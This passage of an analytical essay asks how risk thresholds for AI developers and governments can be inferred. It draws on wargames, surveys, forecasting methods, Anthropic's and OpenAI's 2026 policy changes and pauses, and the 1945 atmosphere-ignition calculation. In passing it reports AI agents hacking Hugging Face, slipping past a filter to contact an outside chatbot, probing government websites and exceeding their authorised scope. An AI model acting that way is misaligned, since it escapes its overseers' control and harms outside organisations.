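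Players rarely objected to nuclear use on moral grounds. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports Pauly's finding that players cited deterrence in twelve games, practical considerations in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three and the precedent that nuclear use would set in one. Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, but the officials who played were apparently not following an absolute prohibition.

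Ludvik also objects that the article gives too little detail about what the players faced. It describes one game only as a "Poland crisis", and if that meant a Soviet intervention like the one in Hungary in 1956, nobody would have expected the United States to use nuclear weapons. Restraint means more when the temptation is strong. The designers of another game had tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and as safe as possible, and the players still saw no good use for them. An AI exercise needs a similar temptation, because a team shows very little about its restraint by pausing when its nearest rival is three years behind.

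The nuclear results give little reason to expect restraint with AI. Officials in these games could show restraint by not launching an attack, and they often had conventional weapons to use instead. An AI developer would have to interrupt work already under way, and may have no substitute for the model it gives up. Fear of retaliation, the most common reason for nuclear restraint, has no close equivalent for a company training a model, although a government might worry that a rival would sabotage its data centres.

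Pauly's use of the players' explanations carries over better. Suppose executives in an exercise halt a training run and explain afterwards that they feared lawsuits. Their threshold would probably rise if the government gave AI companies immunity from liability. Executives who halted because they feared for people's lives might not change their minds.

### Whether the public can stand in for decision-makers

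Researchers often run experiments on members of the public instead of ministers, who are much harder to recruit. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. Only about one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Many people evidently treated the supposed taboo on using nuclear weapons as a preference they would give up for a large enough advantage.

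A survey about AI red lines could include the same kind of test. Researchers could ask people who say that no company should ever build a model that can copy itself whether they would still say so if the model would also cure a common cancer. If half of them changed their answer, the red line would be closer to a very low risk threshold than to an absolute ban.

In the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, Pauly objects to relying on such surveys because the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. His own comparison supports him, since the officials in his games were much more cautious than the Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s.

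Kertzer (2022) drew on broader evidence and found, more reassuringly, that political elites and the public generally reacted in similar ways in 162 comparisons where researchers had tried the same experimental change on both. He also examined 43 years of foreign policy opinion surveys and found that many of the differences between the two groups came from their make-up, such as education and gender, and not from the elites' expertise.

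Pauly and Kertzer can both be right, because two groups can start from different positions and still react alike to a change. Suppose that 70 per cent of the public would support an AI pause, and that support falls to 50 per cent when the question mentions a Chinese rival. Kertzer's results suggest that mentioning the rival might also reduce support among officials by about 20 points. If officials' support started at 45 per cent, it would then fall to about 25 per cent. Experiments on the public are therefore more useful for learning what raises or lowers a threshold than for finding its level. The comparisons Kertzer collected concern political elites, so it is less clear how well they apply to the executives of AI companies.

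### What play cannot show

Players may pause too readily because they know their company will not lose any money. Some may instead race because it makes the game more exciting and they know nobody will die. Hypothetical bias could therefore move the result in either direction. However, John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who had taken part in nuclear games, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis on how realistic they had been.

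People who accept an invitation to an AI crisis exercise expect AI to be dangerous, so they believe a facilitator who tells them that AI agents have escaped. In a real company, the first sign would probably be an odd result that several engineers dismissed as a bug, and the decision might depend on which engineers the chief executive believed. An exercise that leaves out false alarms will make decision-makers look more responsive than they are.

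A two-hour exercise can show that a team is willing to announce a pause, but not that it would keep to one through six months of lost revenue. Nor can it predict what a particular person would do. RAND asks its players to represent the interests of an office without imitating anyone who has held it, and a real secretary of defence might behave quite differently. An executive who wants to seem cautious can also act cautiously in a game, especially if a regulator is watching.

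### Turning a threshold into a forecasting question

An outside forecaster has no company to protect and can consider a developer's finances, rivals and past conduct as well as its promises. A forecast of whether the developer will respect its risk threshold can be scored only if the question specifies a triggering event, an action that counts as a response, a deadline, and a source that settles the answer.

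One set of draft questions about AI governance sought outside forecasts about companies' safety frameworks. Forecasters were to assume that by the end of 2026 Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI had built a model that met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were then to estimate how likely it was that, by the end of 2027, at least one company with such a model would renege on a material commitment in its framework.

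To make this answerable, the draft counted a passage as a commitment only if it used words such as "will", "shall" or "commit to" and set a condition for development, deployment or key security measures. A company would count as reneging if it formally weakened a commitment or if credible evidence emerged that it had failed to carry one out. Doubtful cases would be decided in the company's favour. Some promises still could not be scored. For example, Anthropic had undertaken to make theft of its models by attackers other than states "unlikely", without specifying how unlikely or who would judge.

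This definition treats a company that openly rewrites its policy the same as one that secretly breaks it, although only the second is clearly being dishonest. It would be better to ask about each separately. A low forecast is also ambiguous. Forecasters could trust a company with vague commitments less than one with strict commitments, but still give it a lower probability of reneging because it has promised so little.

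A question about a change of course would be closer to the operative threshold, such as "If OpenAI announces before 2029 that a model has reached its Critical level for self-improvement, will it stop developing that model for at least 30 consecutive days, starting within two weeks of the announcement?" The 30-day minimum rules out the brief, symbolic halt that a literal reading of OpenAI's framework would allow. But OpenAI could still avoid triggering the condition by not making the announcement.

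Another question in the same set asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2028, American law would require independent tests of some AI systems' capabilities. The law would also have to bar developers from releasing any system that crossed a specified threshold until it passed further outside assessments. The draft question excluded auditors with close personal ties to a developer's key employees, including friendships of more than a year. AI safety is a small field, so this rule could disqualify many of the people who know how to do the tests.

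Even a well-defined question may attract very few forecasters. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks when the company will report that a model has reached each of two of its risk levels for AI research. On 16 November 2025, four months after the question opened, the site displayed 14 August 2027 for Level 4 and 22 February 2028 for Level 5. Only two people had made forecasts, so one more forecaster could have moved either date by years, despite the dates' apparent precision.

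These dates also combine a prediction of when a model will have the abilities with a prediction of when Anthropic will admit it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold that Level 4 referred to. A question that depends on a company's own labels can become very hard to resolve when the company changes them. Anyone who cites such a forecast should check its current value, how many people contributed, and whether the question still means what it did when forecasters answered it.

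Forecasters can also help to locate a government's threshold. Suppose a panel estimates the probability that the United States would impose a binding limit on AI training within a year of an AI-caused disaster, and gives these invented answers:

| Deaths in the disaster | Probability of a binding limit within a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 70% |

The probability passes 50 per cent at about 20,000 deaths. This figure describes how the government would react to harm that had already happened, so it is not quite a risk threshold. A government might act on a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths, or might wait until people had died.

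### Why a pause after an incident may have another cause

Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI pause next year at 27 per cent if there is a serious incident and 13 per cent if there isn't. These forecasts are consistent with an incident having no effect on the chance of a pause, so they don't show that an incident would double it.

Imagine that AI progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow:

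| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of a pause if there is an incident | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of a pause if there is no incident | 30% | 2% |

In each column, the chance of a pause is the same with or without an incident. Governments in this example pause because fast progress itself frightens them. But an incident is eight times as likely when progress is fast, so news of one raises the probability of fast progress from 50 to 89 per cent. The chance of a pause given an incident is therefore

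0.89 × 30% + 0.11 × 2% ≈ 27%

Without an incident, the probability of fast progress drops to 39 per cent and that of a pause to 13 per cent, so an incident is evidence that a pause is more likely, though it does not cause one.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a government is equally likely to be careful or careless. Under a careful government, the chance of an incident is 5 per cent, and an incident raises the chance of a pause from 40 to 60 per cent. Under a careless one, the chance of an incident is 40 per cent, and an incident raises the chance of a pause from 2 to 10 per cent. Incidents make a pause more likely in both cases, yet the overall chance of a pause is 16 per cent with an incident and 25 per cent without, because most incidents happen under careless governments.

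These conditional forecasts are enough for an investor who only wants to predict a pause, but a regulator deciding whether to publicise an incident needs to know the incident's effect. One remedy is to include the suspected common cause in the question. If that cause is the pace of progress, forecasters give the chance of a pause with and without an incident, first assuming fast progress and then slow. In the first example, they would answer 30 per cent in both cases if progress is fast and 2 per cent in both if it is slow, so the apparent effect of the incident would vanish. However, a panel can only do this for causes it has thought of.

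Another remedy is to ask about an incident that happens by chance. Forecasters might imagine two worlds that are identical except that in one an engineer notices a fault in time, and in the other she is off sick and 1,000 people die. The effect of the incident is the difference in the chance of a pause between the two worlds. Only one of those worlds can exist, so nobody can check the forecast.

### Scoring forecasts that never resolve

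Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will ever score. Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called reciprocal scoring to address this. The organiser recruits two separate groups of skilled forecasters and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median answer. The method can cover questions about cause and effect, and about events too distant for payment to wait until the outcome is known.

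Suppose the question is by how many percentage points an accident that killed 1,000 people would raise the chance of a binding limit on AI training. If f is a forecaster's answer and m is the other group's median, a simple version of the score is

score = −(f − m)²

If the other group's median is 20 points, someone who answers 18 loses 4 and someone who answers 30 loses 100. A forecaster cannot see the median in advance, but if she believes the other group is capable and trying to get the answer right, her best guess at its median will usually be close to her own best estimate of the truth. This gives her a reason to work carefully on that estimate. Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers and found that forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right.

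The method fails when everyone shares the same mistake. For example, two groups of outsiders who have read the same safety frameworks might put the chance that a company would honour its promise to halt at about 80 per cent. A former employee in one group knows that the board has privately ruled out a halt, and believes the true chance is 10 per cent. She loses 4,900 points if she answers 10 and none if she answers 80. The scoring therefore penalises her for using private information, which a panel most needs when it is trying to see past a company's public statements.

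Agreement between the groups may also show only that the organiser recruited similar people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, for example, the sceptics' final median risk estimate was 0.12 per cent and the worried forecasters' was 20 per cent. Two panels of sceptics would have agreed closely, as would two panels of worried forecasters, and at least one pair would have been badly wrong. If the organiser had instead scored sceptics on how closely they matched the worried group, a sceptic who understood that group would have done best by answering 20 per cent without believing it.

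Organisers can recruit people with different views and sources of information into both groups, and include some questions that will resolve within months to check the groups' accuracy. They can also let the former employee present her evidence to everyone before the forecasting starts. If she persuades the other group, its median will move towards her estimate and she will no longer lose points for answering honestly, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent her from sharing the evidence.

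## What developers did when their thresholds came near

By the end of 2026, several developers had faced the kind of decision that forecasters try to predict. Those decisions are evidence about a developer's operative threshold even if it has never stated one. If a developer releases a model when it estimates the added risk of a catastrophe at 0.5 per cent, then holds back a later model at 3 per cent, its threshold must lie between the two. With enough decisions like these, an outsider could narrow the range without asking the developer.

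The outsider does have to know how large the developer thought the risk was at the time. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that OpenAI trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Those months don't show that OpenAI was willing to run that risk, because it didn't know the risk existed.

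The developer must also have stopped because of the risk. A company might delay a model because its chips are late, a rival has just released a better one, or a government orders it to. Delays for these reasons don't show an upper limit on the risk the company would accept.

A short stop is also weaker evidence than a long one. Suppose a delay of w weeks costs c per week and removes a share s of the risk r of a disaster, which would cause a loss of L. The delay is worthwhile if

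r > (c × w) / (s × L)

If each week of delay costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 10,000 units, and a delay of any length halves the risk, then a six-week delay is worthwhile at risks above 0.12 per cent and a one-year delay at risks above about 1 per cent. A developer that waits six weeks at a risk of 0.5 per cent might therefore consistently refuse to wait a year at the same risk.

### Anthropic's pledge and its first test

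Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Some employees presented this commitment as firm. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

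The policy first placed a substantial demand on Anthropic in May 2025, when evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic released the model anyway, with stronger protections against misuse and theft.

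The stronger protections don't show how much risk would have led Anthropic to withhold the model. That decision would depend on how much risk the company thought remained with the safeguards working.

Anthropic had also changed the standard that it was about to apply. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes it possible to follow this and other revisions:

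| Version | What Anthropic loosened | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own led to more testing, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not call for them |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The longest gap between full evaluations went from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
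| 2.1 (March 2025) | Anthropic no longer promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | The few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risk |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The company no longer promised to pause alone | A pause by one developer could make the world less safe |

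Version 2.2 took effect in the same month that Opus 4 was released. Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable as far as it goes. It was worried about large numbers of people getting help with weapons, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft by an employee. But a company that had just noticed it couldn't meet a standard would also find this argument attractive, and it's impossible to tell from the changelog whether the argument came before or after any such realization.

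Anthropic also tightened the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and version 2.1 added one for models that could help state weapons programmes. Anthropic's models did not yet have these capabilities, whereas several of the loosened provisions concerned capabilities or safeguards the company was already dealing with. This pattern isn't proof of bad faith, because companies learn most about a threshold as they get close to it. But it does mean that a strict threshold for a distant capability is weak evidence of what the company will do when a model reaches it.

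### The end of the unilateral pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic divided its old commitments into things it would do regardless of what its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan said more bluntly that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

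Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen". If so, the revision shows that the company looked ahead to a point where its policy might require a long pause and decided that it would not want to comply. It does not show the company going ahead at a known risk, so it gives no lower limit on Anthropic's threshold.

The policy had made allowances for rivals from the beginning, but much narrower ones. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version broadened this to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". It would also have to acknowledge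 the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what the company would do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
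| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In the first situation, Anthropic's promise to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The table omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is slightly ahead of several rivals, some careful and some not. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case.

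The change also reversed the default for when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, the company started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others fell short. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In those cases, the weaker safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

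Williams and Freund consider what else Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the pledge and paused when required, but the company believed it would then have lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exemption, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the pledge openly and publish regular reports on its risks. They still think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report will.

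Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher but agrees that the announcement was honest. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he writes. He also thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that it should bear the consequences even if breaking them was right. His point about timing matters for learning a developer's real threshold, because a company that withdraws a promise before it falls due gives regulators and rivals time to adjust, which they would not have if it waited until a dangerous model was ready.

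The announcement could have come sooner. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, with its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Companies discuss many policies they never adopt, and Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 only shortly before its release. But for about a year, a well-placed interviewer talking to staff in confidence might have learned more about the threshold Anthropic would act on than anyone could from reading the policy.

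Mowshowitz mentions that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says he has a document setting out when he would think a unilateral pause was a good idea. This may amount to a written threshold. It would be one employee's view, but it would be more useful to a regulator than more vague wording in a public policy.

### Red lines in the same week

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in the same week that it defended two other limits. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to roll back its safeguards. If it refused, it risked losing a $200 million Pentagon contract and being put on what amounted to a government blacklist. A source familiar with Hegseth's meeting with the company said that Anthropic would not drop its objections to AI-controlled weapons and the mass surveillance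 of Americans. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the dispute and the new safety policy.

Mowshowitz gives the company credit for refusing to back down, and has more hope for a stand that a developer takes now than for one it promises to take later. The comparison isn't quite fair to the pause, because a leading developer that paused for years could lose far more than $200 million, along with its position in the industry. The dispute with the Pentagon shows that Anthropic will accept a substantial loss to keep a red line on how customers use its models, but not how much risk from its own research would make it stop.

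### Anthropic's delays later in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down on its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

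No capability threshold can have triggered the training delay directly, because the model did not yet exist to be tested. Amodei said that no specific incident had triggered it either. Instead, his estimate of the danger seems to have changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that work on preventing risks could not keep up unless capabilities advanced more slowly. One reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Weeks before the delay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

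Anthropic argued in February that stopping alone would help nobody, but it delayed on its own nine months later. Its threshold may have fallen, or the estimated risk may have risen past an unchanged threshold. The different lengths of the two pauses could also be enough to explain the change. The old policy might have required Anthropic to stop for years, while under the formula above a six-week delay is worthwhile at a much lower level of risk.

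A six-week delay is still significant if Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, since it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is good enough. It kept releasing models too, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more in early November.

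The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was genuine. In a document filed in October before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and listed this among the risks to its business. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. The statement was also unwelcome news for investors.

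The 15.9 per cent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost nothing. Careful investors had known about the delay for a month, and an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. The gap may show how much competition affects the company's decisions, or it may reflect a wish to test the idea on a small scale first, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment. The company was also moving more than 100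 additional employees, several of them senior, from the teams that build models to work such as alignment and security, a change that outsiders can notice more easily than a training run that hasn't started.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" in an earlier delay, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. If his estimate of the lead is right, that would be a larger sacrifice than six weeks.

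Not every interruption at Anthropic was the company's choice. Its model Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and was unavailable for part of that month. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) refers to "a White House shutdown". If the government ordered the suspension, it is evidence of the government's threshold, not Anthropic's. In August the company said that it had halted outside cyberattack tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, so an incident is the more likely cause of the August measures.

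Amodei wrote in November that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He didn't give a threshold for the probability of disaster. Someone could believe that building AI safely is possible while putting the chance of disaster at 25 per cent, as Amodei did in 2025, or even at 90 per cent.

Amodei would probably object to the demand for a single number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers can change the size of the risk through their choices. That is true, but it is a good reason to set a threshold for the risk that remains after a developer has done what it can, not a reason to have no threshold. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland doubts that the right choices by American companies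 would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 offer a more direct test, because one of its models reached a threshold that the company had written down in advance. This was the Critical level for cyberattack, at which its 2025 framework called for a halt. The sequence below comes from the company's own statements and from news agencies' reports:

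| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What appears to have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | The threshold: OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Probably the attack on Hugging Face in July, though the warning about Astra was also recent |
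| 1 to 3 September | Declared Astra Critical and began releasing it to selected customers, with its strongest cyberattack abilities restricted | The threshold |
| By 25 September | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An incident: an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access |
| 28 September (reported) | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

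OpenAI restricted the work in August, strengthened its controls and then released the model with limits on what most customers could do with it. This did not clearly break its framework. But anyone who took "halt development" to mean a long stop would have been surprised that the release began two days after the company declared the model Critical. In practice, the threshold set a condition on how OpenAI handled the model, and the company met that condition within a month.

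By the cautious standard OpenAI had applied to earlier models, Astra was Critical from 7 August, so the date of the formal declaration mattered less than it seems to. A company that controls when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold can wait until its safeguards are ready and announce both together.

None of this bounds the risk OpenAI would accept. The company released Astra, a model of Critical capability, but outsiders don't know what probability of a catastrophic cyberattack it thought remained once the restrictions were in place. The release was consistent with a very strict threshold if OpenAI believed the probability was 1 in 100,000, but not if it believed it was 1 in 50.

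The broadest pause, in late September, followed an incident, and the August pause in training probably did too. One explanation is that incidents are better evidence than tests. Before July, OpenAI could believe its containment worked, and afterwards it had reason to think its earlier risk estimates were too low. A developer whose threshold had not changed would stop at that point. Another explanation is embarrassment, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

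The September pause helps a little to separate the two. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused after an agent in a training run got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot, which few people outside the company would have noticed. The Associated Press connected the pause with a more embarrassing incident, in which agents had probed American government websites during the summer. The best evidence that a threshold affects a developer's decisions would be a pause that set the developer back and followed an incident the public could never have discovered, but outsiders would seldom hear about such a pause.

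OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may be the most informative step. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of a test result, though no harm had occurred. Its 2025 framework didn't list exceeding an authorised scope among the dangers, although the May 2026 governance framework does cover loss of control. A forecaster relying on the older document would have predicted a halt over a different danger.

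Meta also delayed the release of a model, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the reason was safety and security concerns. He was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and a voluntary delay by one company helped his case. His explanation therefore needs support from someone with less interest in it.

### Four weakened pledges

These cases are few, and news coverage favours dramatic ones. The most systematic evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, for which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines. Some of the new conditions for pausing depended on what competitors did.

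It was normal for companies to weaken their pledges if those pledges could have constrained them. Four of the nine companies did so. Another four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) probably had little to weaken, since the institute urged them to publish a full safety framework. The remaining company, xAI, had a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to decisions about release.

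The reviewers also concluded that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They considered stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". They wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to overrule the internal safety group.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be careful with the grades, which depend on judgement. It matters less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a policy.

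The finding covers only what companies wrote, and a company can weaken a promise without taking the risk that the promise ruled out. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay. Within six months of that date, at least three of the four companies had delayed or restricted a model and given safety as the reason. The companies therefore weakened their promises around the time they began to do some of what they had promised, although they did so for weeks at a time and on terms they set themselves.

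Anthropic came first in the index with a C+, despite having made the most public retreat of the four. The grade covers transparency, research and governance as well as promises, so a regulator shouldn't treat a good overall safety grade as evidence that a company will keep to its thresholds.

### Why the pledges gave way

The harshest explanation is that the developers never intended to honour their thresholds. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka argues that these assurances benefited Anthropic by making it more acceptable to work there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises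 "as soon as the bill comes due". That was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google, which promised an ethics board and then failed to honour the promise.

Thomas partly accepts the charge. He wrote that many employees, including him, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. But he denies that there was a secret version of the policy that explained what it really meant. He says the early versions were ambiguous because nobody had decided how firm a "commitment" was. If he is right, much of the problem was that the company had never fully settled on a threshold, and some employees described it more confidently than they should have.

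Anthropic prefers to explain the change by what it learned, and in announcing the new policy it cited more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. Thomas adds that defining precise thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard. That difficulty plausibly explains why Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with a requirement for a strong argument. It explains less well why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because a company that finds thresholds hard to define can still promise to stop when it can't show that a model is safe.

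Competition explains that part better. Kaplan said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. If competition is the main cause, developers should be more willing to hold back when they are ahead and when the delay is short. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos while it had a lead fits this prediction, as do the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period.

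Karnofsky is only partly right when he says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitment was always conditional, since Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't follow. The 2023 exemption covered an extreme emergency, which is much narrower than ordinary competition, and readers couldn't tell from a general right to amend the policy when Anthropic would use it. The condition that now governs Anthropic's conduct entered the policy in 2024 and became prominent only in 2026.

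The evidence therefore fits a threshold that depends heavily on what rivals do, and that Anthropic worked out gradually and disclosed late. Some outsiders were misled, but deliberate deception isn't needed to explain this. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes a similarly mixed record. It says Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures that outsiders can't easily see.

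In April Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week pause probably doesn't meet that condition, but a delay well beyond January might. Outsiders will learn more from the January decision if Anthropic first publishes its estimate of the risk and the results it needs before training begins. Otherwise, they may not be able to tell whether a January start means that the safety work succeeded or that a rival caught up.

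## What governments did when risk limits were tested

Governments have made far fewer decisions about AI risk than companies have, and the US, the EU, the UK and China do not appear to have published any maximum probability of AI catastrophe that they would accept. Nuclear physics and spaceflight offer better evidence of how officials treat such a limit.

### The atomic test of 1945

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to ignite more air until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945.

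Fourteen years later, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a magazine about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton said he would have stopped if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the earth above about three in a million. Buck wrote that the figure came out slightly lower and the project continued. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calls this the only documented attempt to set an acceptable limit for the risk. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

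The physicists' surviving calculation contains no such probability. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it up in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast hot air would lose it as radiation:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

A fire can spread only if this ratio falls below 1. The three men deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than they do, and the ratio still stayed above 1 at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein puts its lowest value at about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond those of any weapon then under consideration (Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

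Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have turned the physicists' argument that a nuclear test would not ignite the atmosphere into a probability of three in a million. The only sensible basis for a probability would be the chance that the argument was wrong, which the physicists had limited means of judging. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured the relevant reactions before the test. They also report that, according to Compton's memoir, he and Oppenheimer agreed in 1942 that more experiments were needed. The 1946 report still called for further work.

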